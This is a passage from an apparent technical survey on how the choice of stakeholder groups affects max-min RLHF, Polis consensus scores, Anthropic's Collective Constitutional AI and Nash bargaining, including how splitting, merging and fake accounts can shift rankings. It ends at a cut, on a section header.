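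A max-min objective can range from the reward of the worst-off individual, when each person is a separate group, to the average reward, when everyone is in one group. The average reward has no inequality aversion. Announcing a max-min objective therefore reveals little about what a developer will optimize until the groups are known.

*MPO* (2025), a paper on combining policies trained for different preferences, describes max-min training in a way that shows why splitting a group can lower the minimum reward, while adding an identical copy of a group does not change it. The minimum equals the weighted average of the groups' rewards under the weights that make that average lowest. While a group is whole, its parts must share its weight in proportion to their size. Once it is split, all the weight can go to the part with the lowest reward. A copy has the same reward as the original, so adding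 it makes no new averages possible.

The immunity to clones depends partly on the list of groups being otherwise fixed. In MaxMin-RLHF, the developer instead fixes the number of reward models. If there are two models and enough fake accounts make the same distinctive choices, the algorithm may assign one model to the fake accounts and leave two genuine groups to share the other.

The other condition is that the rewards are known exactly. If the developer uses pessimistic estimates, as Zhong and colleagues do, a group that divides its comparisons among four parts may look worse off, because each part has less data. In the medical example, suppose the developer subtracts 0.05 from each group's estimated reward to account for uncertainty, and this deduction doubles to 0.10 for A's parts after the split. The developer then equalises x − 0.10 and 1 − x − 0.05, and A's reward rises from 0.5 to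 0.525. The gain is small, and learning shared traits from everyone's data would shrink it further.

Changing the segments can change the ranking of real answers. Konya and colleagues reproduce some results for a question about how an assistant should handle vaccine information when there is no medical consensus. One of the two answers below proposes giving people all available information and referring them to the CDC, the US public health agency. The other proposes avoiding the topic and leaving it to professionals. Overall, 55% of participants agreed with each answer.

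| Segment | Give information, refer to the CDC | Avoid the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 46% | 55% |
| 33–54 | 56% | 52% |
| 55 and over | 63% | 57% |
| Religious | 55% | 53% |
| Not religious | 55% | 57% |
| Men | 53% | 59% |
| Women | 58% | 51% |
| Minimum over all seven | 46% | 51% |
| Minimum without the age bands | 53% | 51% |

Including the age bands ranks avoiding the topic above giving information, and removing them reverses that order without changing anyone's vote. The decisive segment contained 82 people, so its 46% has a margin of error of about eleven points.

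### Splitting off ten per cent

Groups A and B have 100 members each, and the developer chooses between two policies. Under policy P, 90 members of A get 0.8, the other ten get 0.1, and B's members all get 0.6. Under policy Q, everyone gets 0.55. If A is registered as one group, its average under P is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. The lowest group average is then B's 0.60, so P wins. If the ten are registered separately, the lowest average under P is 0.10, so Q wins.

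The result is less extreme for objectives that also include the other groups. With population weights, policy P scores as follows, and Q scores 0.55 in every row.

| Exponent p | P's score with A whole | P's score with the ten separate | Winner after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.665 | P |
| 0 | 0.662 | 0.624 | P |
| −1 | 0.659 | 0.527 | Q |
| minus infinity | 0.600 | 0.100 | Q |

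Registering a minority separately may reveal a real failure, as with the dialect speakers in the introduction. Suppose the ten are kidney patients, and P's short answers leave out dose limits that matter to them. Reversing the decision gains them 0.45 each, or 4.5 in total, but the other 90 members of A lose 0.25 each and B's members lose 0.05 each, a total of 27.5. Someone who accepts that ratio of about one to six for kidney patients might reject it if the ten only found P's tone irritating, but the max-min objective sets no limit on the ratio. At p = 0, the same split lowers P's score without reversing the decision.

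Suppose the ten really get 0.6 from P and 0.7 from Q, and everyone else's rewards are as before. With truthful reports, P wins whether or not the ten register separately, since its minimum is 0.6 either way. But if they register separately and make their reward from P look like 0.1, Q wins. They gain 0.1 each, and everyone else still loses 27.5 in total. If they stayed in A, the exaggeration would achieve nothing, because even a reported reward of 0 would only lower A's average from 0.78 to 0.72, and B's 0.6 would remain the minimum. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that max-min training was already open to misreporting, but registering separately gives a small group much more power to exploit that.

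In RLHF people don't state rewards, but they can exaggerate through their choices. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, someone whose rewards from two answers differ by 0.1 picks the better one 52.5% of the time, and someone whose rewards differ by 0.6 picks it 64.6% of the time. So the ten only have to pick Q's kind of answer somewhat more often than they otherwise would, and no single choice looks false. If the developer's zero point leaves their reward from Q at 0.7, their fitted reward from P falls to 0.1.

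A max-min objective needs to know how strongly people prefer an answer, because otherwise the kidney patients' 0.1 looks the same as a mild dislike. A developer therefore can't ignore how consistently people choose, even though *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that pooled RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule in the limit where labellers can misreport only which answer they prefer and not how strongly. The developer needs evidence that doesn't come from the group's own labels. A clinician could count the dangerous omissions in P's answers to the kidney patients, but there may be no such check for a complaint about tone.

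### Absorbing a minority

Mergers can do more damage, as an example with three groups shows. Suppose a share x of an assistant's answers suits a majority group A, y suits a minority M, and z suits a third group B, with x + y + z = 1. Each group's reward is its share, so the policy that maximizes the lowest reward gives each group 1/3.

Now M joins A in a federation in which A's people are 70% of the members. The federation's score is 0.7x + 0.3y, so the developer raises it fastest by serving A's people and stops serving M. Setting 0.7x equal to z gives x = 0.588 and z = 0.412. A's reward rises from 0.333 to 0.588 and B's rises to 0.412, while M's falls to zero. The objective still rises from 0.333 to 0.412, as the inequality above implies for a merger.

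This gives A a reason to invite M into the federation, and A loses nothing by promising M a voice in it. B also gains, so B has no reason to object. M's members could object, but they may not find out, because nobody reports a separate score for them after the merger.

Mergers raise the score at every p below 1, provided that the combined group keeps the combined weight and that weights are proportional to membership. Maximising a power mean is the same as maximising the weighted sum of φ(u), where φ(u) = uᵖ/p, or ln u at p = 0. For p below 1 this function is concave, meaning that it flattens as u grows. Jensen's inequality then says that for two groups with weights w₁ and w₂,

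$$(w_1+w_2)\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{w_1u_1+w_2u_2}{w_1+w_2}\right)\;\ge\; w_1\varphi(u_1)+w_2\varphi(u_2),$$

with equality only if u₁ = u₂. The left side is the merged group's contribution, and the right side is what the two groups contributed separately.

In the introduction's example, three groups of equal size have rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with a harmonic mean of 0.36. If the groups at 0.2 and 0.8 merge, their average reward is 0.5, the same as the other group's, and the harmonic mean rises to 0.50, although nobody is better off. The table lists this gain alongside the reward that A obtained from four registrations in the two-group medical example.

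| Exponent p | A's reward with four registrations | Score of the three groups before the merger | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| minus infinity | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

As p falls, cloning pays less and merging raises the score more. Stronger inequality aversion therefore can't protect against both.

With equal group weights, Jensen's inequality no longer determines whether a merger raises or lowers the score, because a merger also reduces the number of groups. Three groups at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 have a geometric mean of 0.50, and merging the two at 0.8 lowers it to 0.40.

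### Fixing the groups in advance

A developer can publish the list of groups before collecting any comparisons and refuse later changes. This stops the ten members of A from registering after they see that P is winning, and stops A from absorbing M halfway through. It doesn't stop whoever writes the list from choosing convenient groups, and it keeps out any group missing from the list.

Standard demographic categories can hide people who are badly off, even though the categories look neutral. Konya and colleagues define each segment by a single attribute. Suppose that young men, young women, old men and old women each make up a quarter of the population, and a policy gives young men and old women 0.8 but young women and old men 0.2. The young, the old, men and women all average 0.5, so the minimum over these four segments is 0.5, although half of the people get 0.2. Adding a segment for every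 combination of attributes would reveal the people who get 0.2, but the number of combinations grows quickly and many would contain only a handful of participants.

A developer can also choose groups by looking at preferences before training begins. Brodkey and colleagues set aside 375 of their 3,744 coffee raters to measure how closely each candidate group's preferences between pairs of coffees matched the whole sample's. They used the results to pick five subgroups by judgment, three of which ran against the general pattern. In a second study, with ratings written by a language model, they instead used a rule that took the four least typical candidates and one that was more typical. A published rule is easier to check than an organiser's discretion. But someone looking for a group that could veto a policy would also search for the least typical groups, so the developer has to set the rule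 before anyone knows which policy is ahead.

### Minimum group sizes

A minimum group size stops the ten members of A from qualifying as a group. Konya and colleagues drew their segments so that each had at least 100 participants in the final vote, a tenth of the total. Thresholds also reduce the damage from noisy estimates. With a threshold of 100 in the example, neither the kidney patients nor the people who dislike P's tone qualify, and P wins either way.

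In practice, groups below the threshold are merged. The race segments in the final vote were White, Black and Other. Asian, Hispanic and mixed-race participants each made up less than a tenth of the sample, so they were all counted as Other, which made up about a fifth. Support for the medical policy in Other was 76%, above the overall minimum of 70%. If 55% of Asian participants and about 86% of the rest of Other had supported the policy, the published figure would have been the same, but the true minimum would have been 55%.

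A threshold on group size can serve to avoid poor estimates or to stop small groups from vetoing a policy. Better statistical methods, such as learning shared traits as Mukherjee and colleagues do, can lower the threshold needed for good estimates, but they don't help prevent vetoes. Ten people with 90 fake accounts would also meet a threshold of 100.

Konya and colleagues' more flexible formula replaces the cutoff with a gradual adjustment. It is a weighted average of the segments' agreement in which segment j has weight

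$$e^{\alpha(b-a_j)}\,s_j^{\beta},$$

where a_j is the segment's agreement, b the lowest agreement of any segment and s_j the segment's share of the population. The parameter α controls how much extra weight goes to less favourable segments, and β controls how much size matters. At α = 0 and β = 1 the formula gives overall agreement, and as α grows it approaches the minimum.

If the rewards in the split example are treated as agreement rates and β = 1, then at α = 2 registering the ten separately lowers P's score from 0.66 to 0.59, which is still above Q's 0.55. At α = 3, P's score falls to 0.54 and Q wins. By choosing α, a developer can decide roughly how badly a group of a given size must fare before it overturns a decision.

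Whether an even split changes a segment's total weight depends on β. At β = 1, the parts together weigh as much as the original segment. Konya and colleagues also suggest β = 1/2, which gives small segments more than their proportional weight. But this also rewards splitting, because four equal parts have a combined weight of 4 × (s/4)^(1/2) = 2s^(1/2), twice the original.

### Guarantees for every group separately

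Brodkey and colleagues (2026) measure each group's distortion separately instead of combining the groups' scores. A group's distortion is the welfare that its own best fixed mixture of answers would have given it, divided by the welfare it actually gets. The 28% gap in their coffee test is a distortion of 1.28. Their algorithm learns one policy that bounds the distortion of every listed group.

The algorithm keeps a mixture of answers and a weight for each group. When a user arrives, it serves a weighted blend of the mixtures of all the groups to which the user belongs. The user compares two answers, and the algorithm updates the mixture and weight of each of those groups. With enough comparisons, each group's distortion is at most

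$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1},$$

where β now measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At β = 1 this is 1.08, so every group gets at least 92% of its benchmark. At β = 4 it is 2.07, and the guarantee drops to 48%. Their results were better than that guarantee. In the coffee study with β = 4, the worst group's average distortion was 1.09.

Under such a guarantee, a new group can't veto anything. In the split example, if the assistant knows who the ten are, it can give them Q's kind of answer and give everyone else P's. The ten gain little by exaggerating, because they would get those answers anyway. Adding groups only loosens the error bound for the others, and the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. With 10,000 comparisons and Brodkey and colleagues' settings for the coffee study, going from 6 groups to 600 raises the main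 error term by about 40% for a bound that holds with 95% probability. A group of 5% needs ten times as many comparisons in total as a group of 50% to reach the same error.

Absorption is also less of a threat, because M can stay on the list after joining the federation. The guarantee then covers the federation's average and M's average separately. If M is not on the list, the guarantee covers only the federation's average.

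Overlap between groups creates a new problem. Brodkey and colleagues describe three equally common kinds of user who all want the same answer. One group contains kinds 1 and 2, and the other contains kinds 2 and 3. A policy that gives only kind 2 the right answer has a distortion of 2 in each group but 3 in the whole population, because kind 2 counts towards both groups' averages. People who belong to many groups can therefore make all of them look well served. Including the whole population as a group exposes this, and Brodkey and colleagues do so in both of their studies. The problem doesn't arise when the groups cover everyone without overlapping.

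The evidence so far is narrow, covering four coffees and six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Brodkey and colleagues also chose several of the groups because they disagreed with the majority, a choice that favours a method that treats groups differently. The coffee study does show that a single learned mixture can serve a minority badly, since even picking a coffee uniformly at random gave the worst group a lower average distortion (1.12) than the mixture did.

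The method personalises its answers, so it needs each user's group memberships when it answers, and an assistant without accounts may not have them. Personalisation also doesn't settle disputes about what the assistant does for other people, such as whether it should write political attack adverts for anyone who asks. If one policy must serve everyone, the guarantee is impossible in general. When K groups each want a different answer, at least one of them gets its answer at most 1/K of the time, so its distortion is at least K.

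## Polis opinion groups and Anthropic's public constitution

MaxMin-RLHF sorts annotators into groups by the answers they choose, so nobody has to register a group. Polis, an open-source web application for large online consultations, similarly derives opinion groups from people's votes on short statements. It then scores each statement by multiplying the groups' agreement rates, to find statements that every group supports. In 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment that used this score to choose principles for training a language model.

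### Collecting statements from the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the experiment, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. The experiment builds on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares pairs of answers using written principles, and the developer trains on those comparisons. The list of principles is called the constitution, and a typical principle is "Choose the response that is most respectful".

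A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography. Screening questions limited the sample to people who had read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without this filter drew more spam. Participants voted agree, disagree or pass on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and after 30 votes they could add their own. The organisers supplied 21 seed statements so that the first participants had something to vote on, and took seven of them from Anthropic's existing constitution.

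Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and statements that a constitution could not put into practice, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275 statements.

### How Polis finds opinion groups

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the method, which runs again and again while votes come in.

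1. Polis builds a vote matrix with one row per participant and one column per statement. An agreement is +1, a disagreement −1 and a pass 0. Most participants see only some of the statements, so Polis fills each gap with the average of that column. It leaves out people with fewer than seven votes, who would otherwise pile up in the middle of the map.
2. Principal component analysis finds the two directions along which the votes differ most, and gives every participant a position on a two-dimensional map. Filling gaps with averages pulls people with few votes towards the centre, so Polis moves them outwards by a factor of √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ the number the person voted on. For someone who voted on 38 of 275 statements, the factor is about 2.7.
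3. The k-means algorithm divides the map into K groups. It places K centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Polis first makes 100 small clusters to speed up the display, then groups those clusters for each K from 2 to 5.
4. Polis picks the K with the best silhouette coefficient, a measure that is high when people are close to their own group and far from the others. A new K must come out best four times in a row before Polis adopts it, so that the number of groups doesn't flicker.

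Small and colleagues illustrate the result with a 2015 consultation in Taiwan on whether Uber should be legal. After filtering, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained, and Polis found one group for Uber and one against it. Both groups agreed that drivers should have liability insurance. The map's first axis accounted for 22% of the variation in votes and its second for 6.2%. More than 70% of the variation therefore did not appear on the map, so two people at the same spot can disagree about a great deal.

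### Group-informed consensus

Once it has the groups, Polis scores every statement. For group g and statement s, let A be the number of agreements and N the number of votes of any kind. The score is

$$C(s)=\prod_{g}P(g,s),\qquad P(g,s)=\frac{A+1}{N+2}.$$

The 1 and the 2 in the formula are smoothing counts. They make the estimated agreement 1/2 when there are no votes and prevent division by zero. With 45 agreements in 50 votes, the estimate is 46/52, or 0.885 instead of 0.9. If nobody in a group agrees, it is 0.083 after ten votes and 0.0098 after a hundred. Small and colleagues call this score group-aware consensus. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, calls it group-informed consensus, and its *Group Informed Consensus* gives the score's purpose as countering the "tyranny of the majority". Even a single small group united against a statement can keep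 the statement's score low.

If we treat a group's agreement rate as its reward, the group-informed consensus score C(s) is a Nash product, so it ranks statements in the same order as the power mean at p = 0 with equal group weights. In bargaining theory, the Nash product multiplies what each party gains compared with having no deal. In Polis, the zero point for each group is a statement that nobody in it supports. Small and colleagues don't derive the score from bargaining theory, and *Community by Design* (2025) calls it "largely ad hoc".

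The score has one factor for each group, whatever the group's size. In Anthropic's consultation, Polis found two groups, with 708 and 386 participants. If everyone votes on a statement and both groups agree at the same rate, one vote in the smaller group moves the score about 1.8 times as much as one vote in the larger group. Other systems compromise between weighting groups by size and weighting them equally. For example, *Community by Design* describes a system for awarding grants that gives larger groups more weight, but less than in proportion to their numbers.

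The two groups add up to 1,094 people, 92 more than the survey company recruited, and Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference. It may arise because Polis recognises people by a browser cookie (Gelauff, 2026, *It Takes Three to Converse*), so someone who clears cookies can count as several participants. If so, some people voted under more than one identity without intending to manipulate the result.

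### From scores to a trained model

The 275 statements had scores from 0.04 to 0.96, with an average of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. The scores had no natural cutoff, so Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. The last statement they added had a score of 0.723.

No factor in the product can exceed 1, so every selected statement had an estimated agreement of at least 72% in both groups. A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each. The statements that failed included two opposites from the seed list, one putting the common good above individual preferences and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare.

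The team then merged similar statements by hand so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people had submitted it. They reworded the results as instructions and ended up with 75 principles. About half of the concepts also appeared in the existing constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

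Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and the random seeds.

| Test | Public constitution | Existing constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating from human comparisons | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating from human comparisons | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

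The ratings are Elo scores, as in chess, so a gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference "only just statistically significant". On BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out the necessary information, the public model was less biased in all nine social categories. On OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with those of Americans of different political views, the public model was two to three points less representative of every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion.

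These tests compare two lists of principles, so they can't show whether the groups were the right ones. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. Whether a different grouping would have produced a different model depends first on whether it would have changed the ranking.

### Counting one group as two

Suppose statement S has an agreement rate of 0.9 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, and statement T has a rate of 0.65 in both. The table omits the smoothing counts, which hardly matter in large groups.

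| How the groups count | Score of S | Score of T | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group once | 0.45 | 0.42 | S |
| Second group as two | 0.23 | 0.27 | T |
| First group as two | 0.41 | 0.27 | S |
| Minimum instead of product | 0.50 | 0.65 | T |

In the second row, the weaker rate of 0.5 enters the product twice, so S falls behind although nobody has changed a vote. Population weights would make an even split harmless here too, as would the minimum, but the minimum ranks T first even before the split. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) finds that in Polis data with two groups the minimum closely tracks the product. The two can still rank particular statements differently, as they do here.

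The statements in Anthropic's constitution had much higher agreement than S and T, but their ranking can reverse in the same way. A statement with agreement rates of 0.98 and 0.75 in the two groups scores 0.735, just ahead of one with 0.85 and 0.86, which scores 0.731. If the second group counts as two, the scores become 0.55 and 0.63, and the order reverses.

Clustering software wouldn't normally divide a group into identical halves, because it separates people who vote differently. If the second group's 0.5 on statement S is the average of a half at 0.9 and a half at 0.1, the score of S falls to 0.08. By Jensen's inequality, splitting a group into equal-sized halves that disagree about a statement lowers its score at least as much as splitting it into identical halves. The score of T could also fall further if the halves disagree about it, so the new ranking depends on how much they disagree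 about each statement.

More groups also make any fixed score harder to reach. To score 0.723, a statement with equal support in every group needs about 85% support with two groups, 90% with three, 92% with four and 94% with five. Anthropic based its cutoff on a count of ideas, so the cutoff would have moved with the scores, but a cutoff from one consultation means little in another. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a consultation on AI regulation, run by the vTaiwan project in Taiwan, in which Polis identified five opinion groups.

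Using too few groups can hide a minority, as the federation did in the max-min example. If 70 people in a group of 700 all reject a statement and 95% of the others accept it, the group's acceptance rate is 0.855. If the other group's rate is 0.85, the score is 0.727, high enough for inclusion in Anthropic's constitution. If Polis had listed the 70 as a third group, the score would have been about 0.01. The score therefore protects a small united group only if the algorithm finds that group. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) questions whether k-means suits this purpose, because it minimises the total distance between participants and their centres and may leave some people far from their group's centre. It points to fair clustering algorithms, whose objectives include representing participants well.

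### Fake accounts when software draws the groups

In the multi-party method of Zhong and colleagues, a group gained by registering several times, but this doesn't work directly in Polis. Two hundred accounts that cast identical votes have identical rows in the vote matrix, so they land on the same point of the map and in the same group. The group grows but still supplies one factor. This and the rest of this subsection are inferences from the published method, since neither Small and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report testing Polis with fake accounts.

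Extra accounts can still change a score by diluting a rival group's agreement. Suppose groups of 700 and 400 people agree with a statement at rates of 0.9 and 0.8, for a score of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If 100 accounts join the smaller group by voting like it on most statements but reject this one, that group's rate falls to 320/500, or 0.64, and the score to 0.58. Adding them to the larger group instead would lower the score only to 0.63. Equal group weights protect small groups from being outvoted, but they also mean that it takes fewer extra accounts to change the score through a small group than through a large one.

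Accounts can also move the boundary between groups, which k-means draws halfway between their centres. If 100 people are around −1 on a line and 100 are around +1, the boundary is at 0. Adding 50 accounts at +4 to the right-hand group moves its centre to +2 and the boundary to 0.5. Real participants between 0 and 0.5 then belong to the left-hand group, which changes the agreement rates of both groups. The effect is harder to predict on the actual map, because new votes can also rotate its two axes.

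The number of groups may be the point most vulnerable to manipulation. A block of identical accounts far from everyone else scores near the maximum on the silhouette measure, since the distance between its members is zero. A large enough block could lead Polis to report one more group, which would contribute a factor to every score just as the other groups do. If the new group rejected every statement, all scores would shrink by about the same proportion and the ranking would stay the same. To change the ranking, it would have to reject some statements and accept others. Because Polis allows at most five groups, a new one could also force two genuine groups together, as in MaxMin-RLHF when the number of reward models is fixed.

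The rules that Small and colleagues describe offer little protection against fake participants. The seven-vote minimum keeps uninformative participants off the map, and requiring a new number of groups to be selected four times in a row keeps the display stable, but patient fake participants would satisfy both rules. Anthropic's consultation was less exposed because a survey company recruited the participants, while many Polis conversations are open to anyone with the link. Gelauff excluded 2 of 271 collected conversations over concerns about the integrity of the votes, which suggests that such problems occur but doesn't show how common they are. Identity checks would address fake accounts, but they wouldn't settle how many groups there should be.

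### Who chooses the number of groups

Organisers can't set the number of groups in Polis. In *Confused user experience with Polis*, a GitHub discussion, a Polis developer explains that organisers could bias the results by choosing the number that best fits a "desired" narrative. The developer also suggests that people who want more detail can download the votes and cluster them in other ways. The restriction therefore applies to Polis's own report, and organisers can still publish another analysis.

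The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* says that there is no one "right way" to detect groups, and that the developers' choice, k-means, is an old and limited method but easy to interpret. The project's *Opinion Group* adds that organisers could define groups without an algorithm, using people's responses to a few hand-picked statements. Whoever picked those statements would then have much the same influence as someone who draws up a list of stakeholders. The project also warns that group-informed consensus can vary significantly with the chosen groups.

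If organisers do not make the decision, the software does. Gelauff collected 271 Polis conversations and analysed in detail 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clear voting period. The study shows that the final groups depend on the order in which votes arrived, because Polis starts from the previous result each time it updates its groups. The exported data contain only the final state, and Gelauff could not recover the reported groups from them.

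Gelauff clustered the final votes from 112 conversations without that history, again allowing two to five groups. The number of groups matched the reported one in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in 9. Polis had reported two groups in 75% of the conversations for which a number was available, while the new calculation gave two in 62.5%. So in more than a third of the conversations, the number of factors in the consensus score depended on how Polis processed the votes, though Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are better. Gelauff did not rank the statements again under the new groups, so the effect on the rankings is unknown.

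### What organisers still control

Organisers influence the groups through the statements they write, because Polis builds its map from votes on statements. Gelauff found that organisers wrote a median of 23 seed statements before opening a conversation, close to Anthropic's 21. Of the votes on these opening seeds, 29.4% were disagreements, compared with 17.0% of the votes on participants' statements. Statements that divide people contribute more to the variation from which Polis derives its map, so a few contentious seeds may strongly influence what the groups disagree about, though Gelauff doesn't test this.

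Moderation has a similar effect. When an organiser rejects a statement, Polis sets the votes on it to zero before it clusters people again. In about half of the conversations with a known moderation policy, statements appeared only after the organiser had approved them, and organisers rejected nearly half of all statements that participants submitted. This could let them remove a dividing line they found inconvenient, but the evidence on their motives is fairly reassuring. Rejected statements drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement than other statements in the same conversation with as many votes, mostly because more people passed rather than disagreed. This is what one would expect if organisers mostly removed unclear or irrelevant statements, although an average over 1,212 statements can't rule out abuse in particular conversations. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis relies on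 "benevolent moderators".

The developers' choices affect which statements get votes. Under the intended formula, Polis shows a statement more often if people agree with it. With ten votes each and all else equal, a statement that everyone accepts gets 121 times the priority of one that everyone rejects. Polis also records a statement's author as agreeing with it. Using authors' earlier votes, Gelauff estimated that authors probably disagreed with 18.5% of the participant statements that could be tested. The automatic vote matters when a group has cast only a few votes on a statement, but hardly at all after a hundred.

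Gelauff recommends that organisers analyse the complete votes themselves once a conversation has closed, and state their priorities explicitly. This would remove the dependence on the order of votes, but it would also let an organiser try several groupings and publish one, which the developers wanted to prevent. Publishing the scores for every number of groups from two to five would limit that freedom, because readers could see which statements rank near the top in all four versions and which depend on the number chosen. Anthropic released its anonymised votes and its calculations, so anyone can check which of the 95 ideas would have survived with three groups instead of two.

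## Nash bargaining between groups: merging, newcomers and population monotonicity

The product in Polis's consensus score, like the p = 0 objective of Zhong and colleagues, goes back to a theory of bargaining that John Nash published in 1950. In Nash's model, the parties can have any outcome from a given set if they all agree on it, and otherwise they fall back on a disagreement point d. Each outcome gives party i a reward uᵢ. Nash proved that only one rule meets four conditions. It never picks an outcome if another would help some party and hurt none, and it treats parties in identical positions alike. Its choice does not depend on the units of anyone's reward, and it does not change when outcomes that the rule would have passed over disappear from the set. The rule picks the outcome that maximises

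$$\prod_i (u_i-d_i).$$

Bargaining theorists later studied how this rule behaves when some parties merge or a new party arrives. Their results matter for any objective that has one factor per stakeholder group.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

Suppose three people can divide a dollar if all three agree on the shares, and get nothing otherwise. Nash bargaining maximizes the product of their shares, so each person gets 1/3. If two of them bargain as one, the product becomes y(1 − y), where y is the pair's share. This is largest when y is 1/2, which gives each member 1/4 if they split it equally. Merging lowers each member's share from 1/3 to 1/4 and raises the outsider's from 1/3 to 1/2.

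John Harsanyi pointed this out in a 1977 book on game theory. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) describes how a person can be worse off bargaining as a member of a coalition than bargaining alone. The result also holds for more than three people. If m out of n people merge, each of them gets 1/(m(n − m + 1)) of the dollar instead of 1/n, which is a smaller share whenever at least two people merge and at least one stays outside. For example, if nine out of ten people form a union, they get 1/18 each, while the tenth gets 1/2.

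If the merged pair splits back into two bargainers, its total rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the same total the caveat group obtained from two registrations at p = 0 in the earlier cloning table.

Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, treat a coalition as a single "institutional player" whose preferences combine those of its members. They show that under their version of Nash's rule, forming a coalition never benefits its members in pure bargaining, where no one gains anything unless everyone agrees. According to Vidal-Puga, they explain this paradox by noting that each person has a "right to talk" before the merger, while the coalition keeps only one, which improves the outsiders' position.

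### When merging pays

Merging can benefit a coalition that has a fallback option. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues study two cable operators in separate markets, each negotiating with a broadcaster for the right to carry its signal. They show that merging the operators can increase their bargaining power.

The following example shows one way this can happen. In each of two towns, an operator and a broadcaster divide revenue of 1. The broadcaster's reward is the money it gets, and the operator's is the square root of its money, so the first few cents matter most to the operator. Nash bargaining maximises the product √x(1 − x), which gives the operator x = 1/3. Suppose the operators merge, pool their income and negotiate with each broadcaster separately. If talks fail in one town, they still have the income from the other, so the first few cents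 from each deal matter less to them. When each deal maximises the Nash product given the other, the merged firm gets about 0.46 in each town.

A single AI policy resembles the shared dollar more than the two towns, because stakeholder groups that merge have no second policy to fall back on. (In weighted voting, where merged voters add up their votes, a merger can raise or lower their power.) But the pair in the dollar game divides its money evenly, while a developer who scores a federation by its members' average has no reason to divide benefits evenly among them. The possibility of an uneven split mattered in the max-min example, where a majority group A absorbed a minority M.

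Suppose the developer maximises the Nash product for the same three groups, with equal group weights. Let x, y and z be the shares of answers that suit A, M and the third group B. The best policy gives each group 1/3. After A and M merge, A's people make up 70% of the federation, and the developer maximises (0.7x + 0.3y)z. Answers that suit A raise the federation's score more than answers that suit M, so the best policy is x = z = 1/2 and y = 0. The combined share of A and M falls from 2/3 to 1/2, as the paradox predicts, but A's own share rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

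### Giving a coalition more weight

The obvious fix is to give the merged pair the weight of two bargainers. The developer then maximises y²(1 − y), which is largest when the pair's share y is 2/3, so each member gets 1/3 again. In general, if a coalition of m out of n people has weight m, it gets m/n of the dollar, and merging neither helps nor hurts its members as long as they share evenly.

The economist Ehud Kalai showed in 1977 that unequal weights like these can arise from an unweighted rule by replicating the players. Suppose player 1 appears m times and player 2 appears n times, and every copy gets the same reward as its original. The ordinary Nash product over all m + n players is then

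$$u_1^{\,m}\,u_2^{\,n},$$

the same as a two-player product with weights m and n. Kalai's result gives a meaning to the weights, as the number of people for whom each bargainer speaks.

Vidal-Puga models the negotiation as a game in which a randomly chosen member of each coalition proposes a division of the total, and the other members accept or reject it. If every coalition approves its own proposal, a draw selects one, and the remaining coalitions vote on it. After a rejection, there is a chance that the proposer, or the proposer's whole coalition, has to leave with whatever it can get alone; otherwise the players start again. In Vidal-Puga's earlier model, every coalition had the same chance in the draw, which gives each member of the pair 1/4 in the dollar game. The new model makes a coalition's chance proportional to its size, so everyone is equally likely to make the final proposal.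 Each of the three people then gets 1/3, whether or not two of them merge.

Vidal-Puga applies both models to an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis, in which three players can earn 5.19 together and two of them consider merging. If everyone has the same information, the two can earn 2.5 without the third player. If their information differs, they can't fully rely on each other and earn only 2. The table gives the payoff to each of these two players.

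| Information | Bargaining separately | Merged, one right to talk | Merged, one right per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | 1.219 | 1.250 | 1.250 |
| Different | 1.135 | 1.125 | 1.167 |

With one right per coalition, merging benefits the players only when they share their information. With one right per member, they gain 1/32 each whether or not they share it. Vidal-Puga (2012), in the published version of the paper, identifies the general rule behind the model as a weighted Shapley value. The Shapley value gives each participant a payoff based on what it adds to the others; here the participants are coalitions, weighted by size. The paradox disappears in convex games, where a player adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one.

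### Members who contribute nothing

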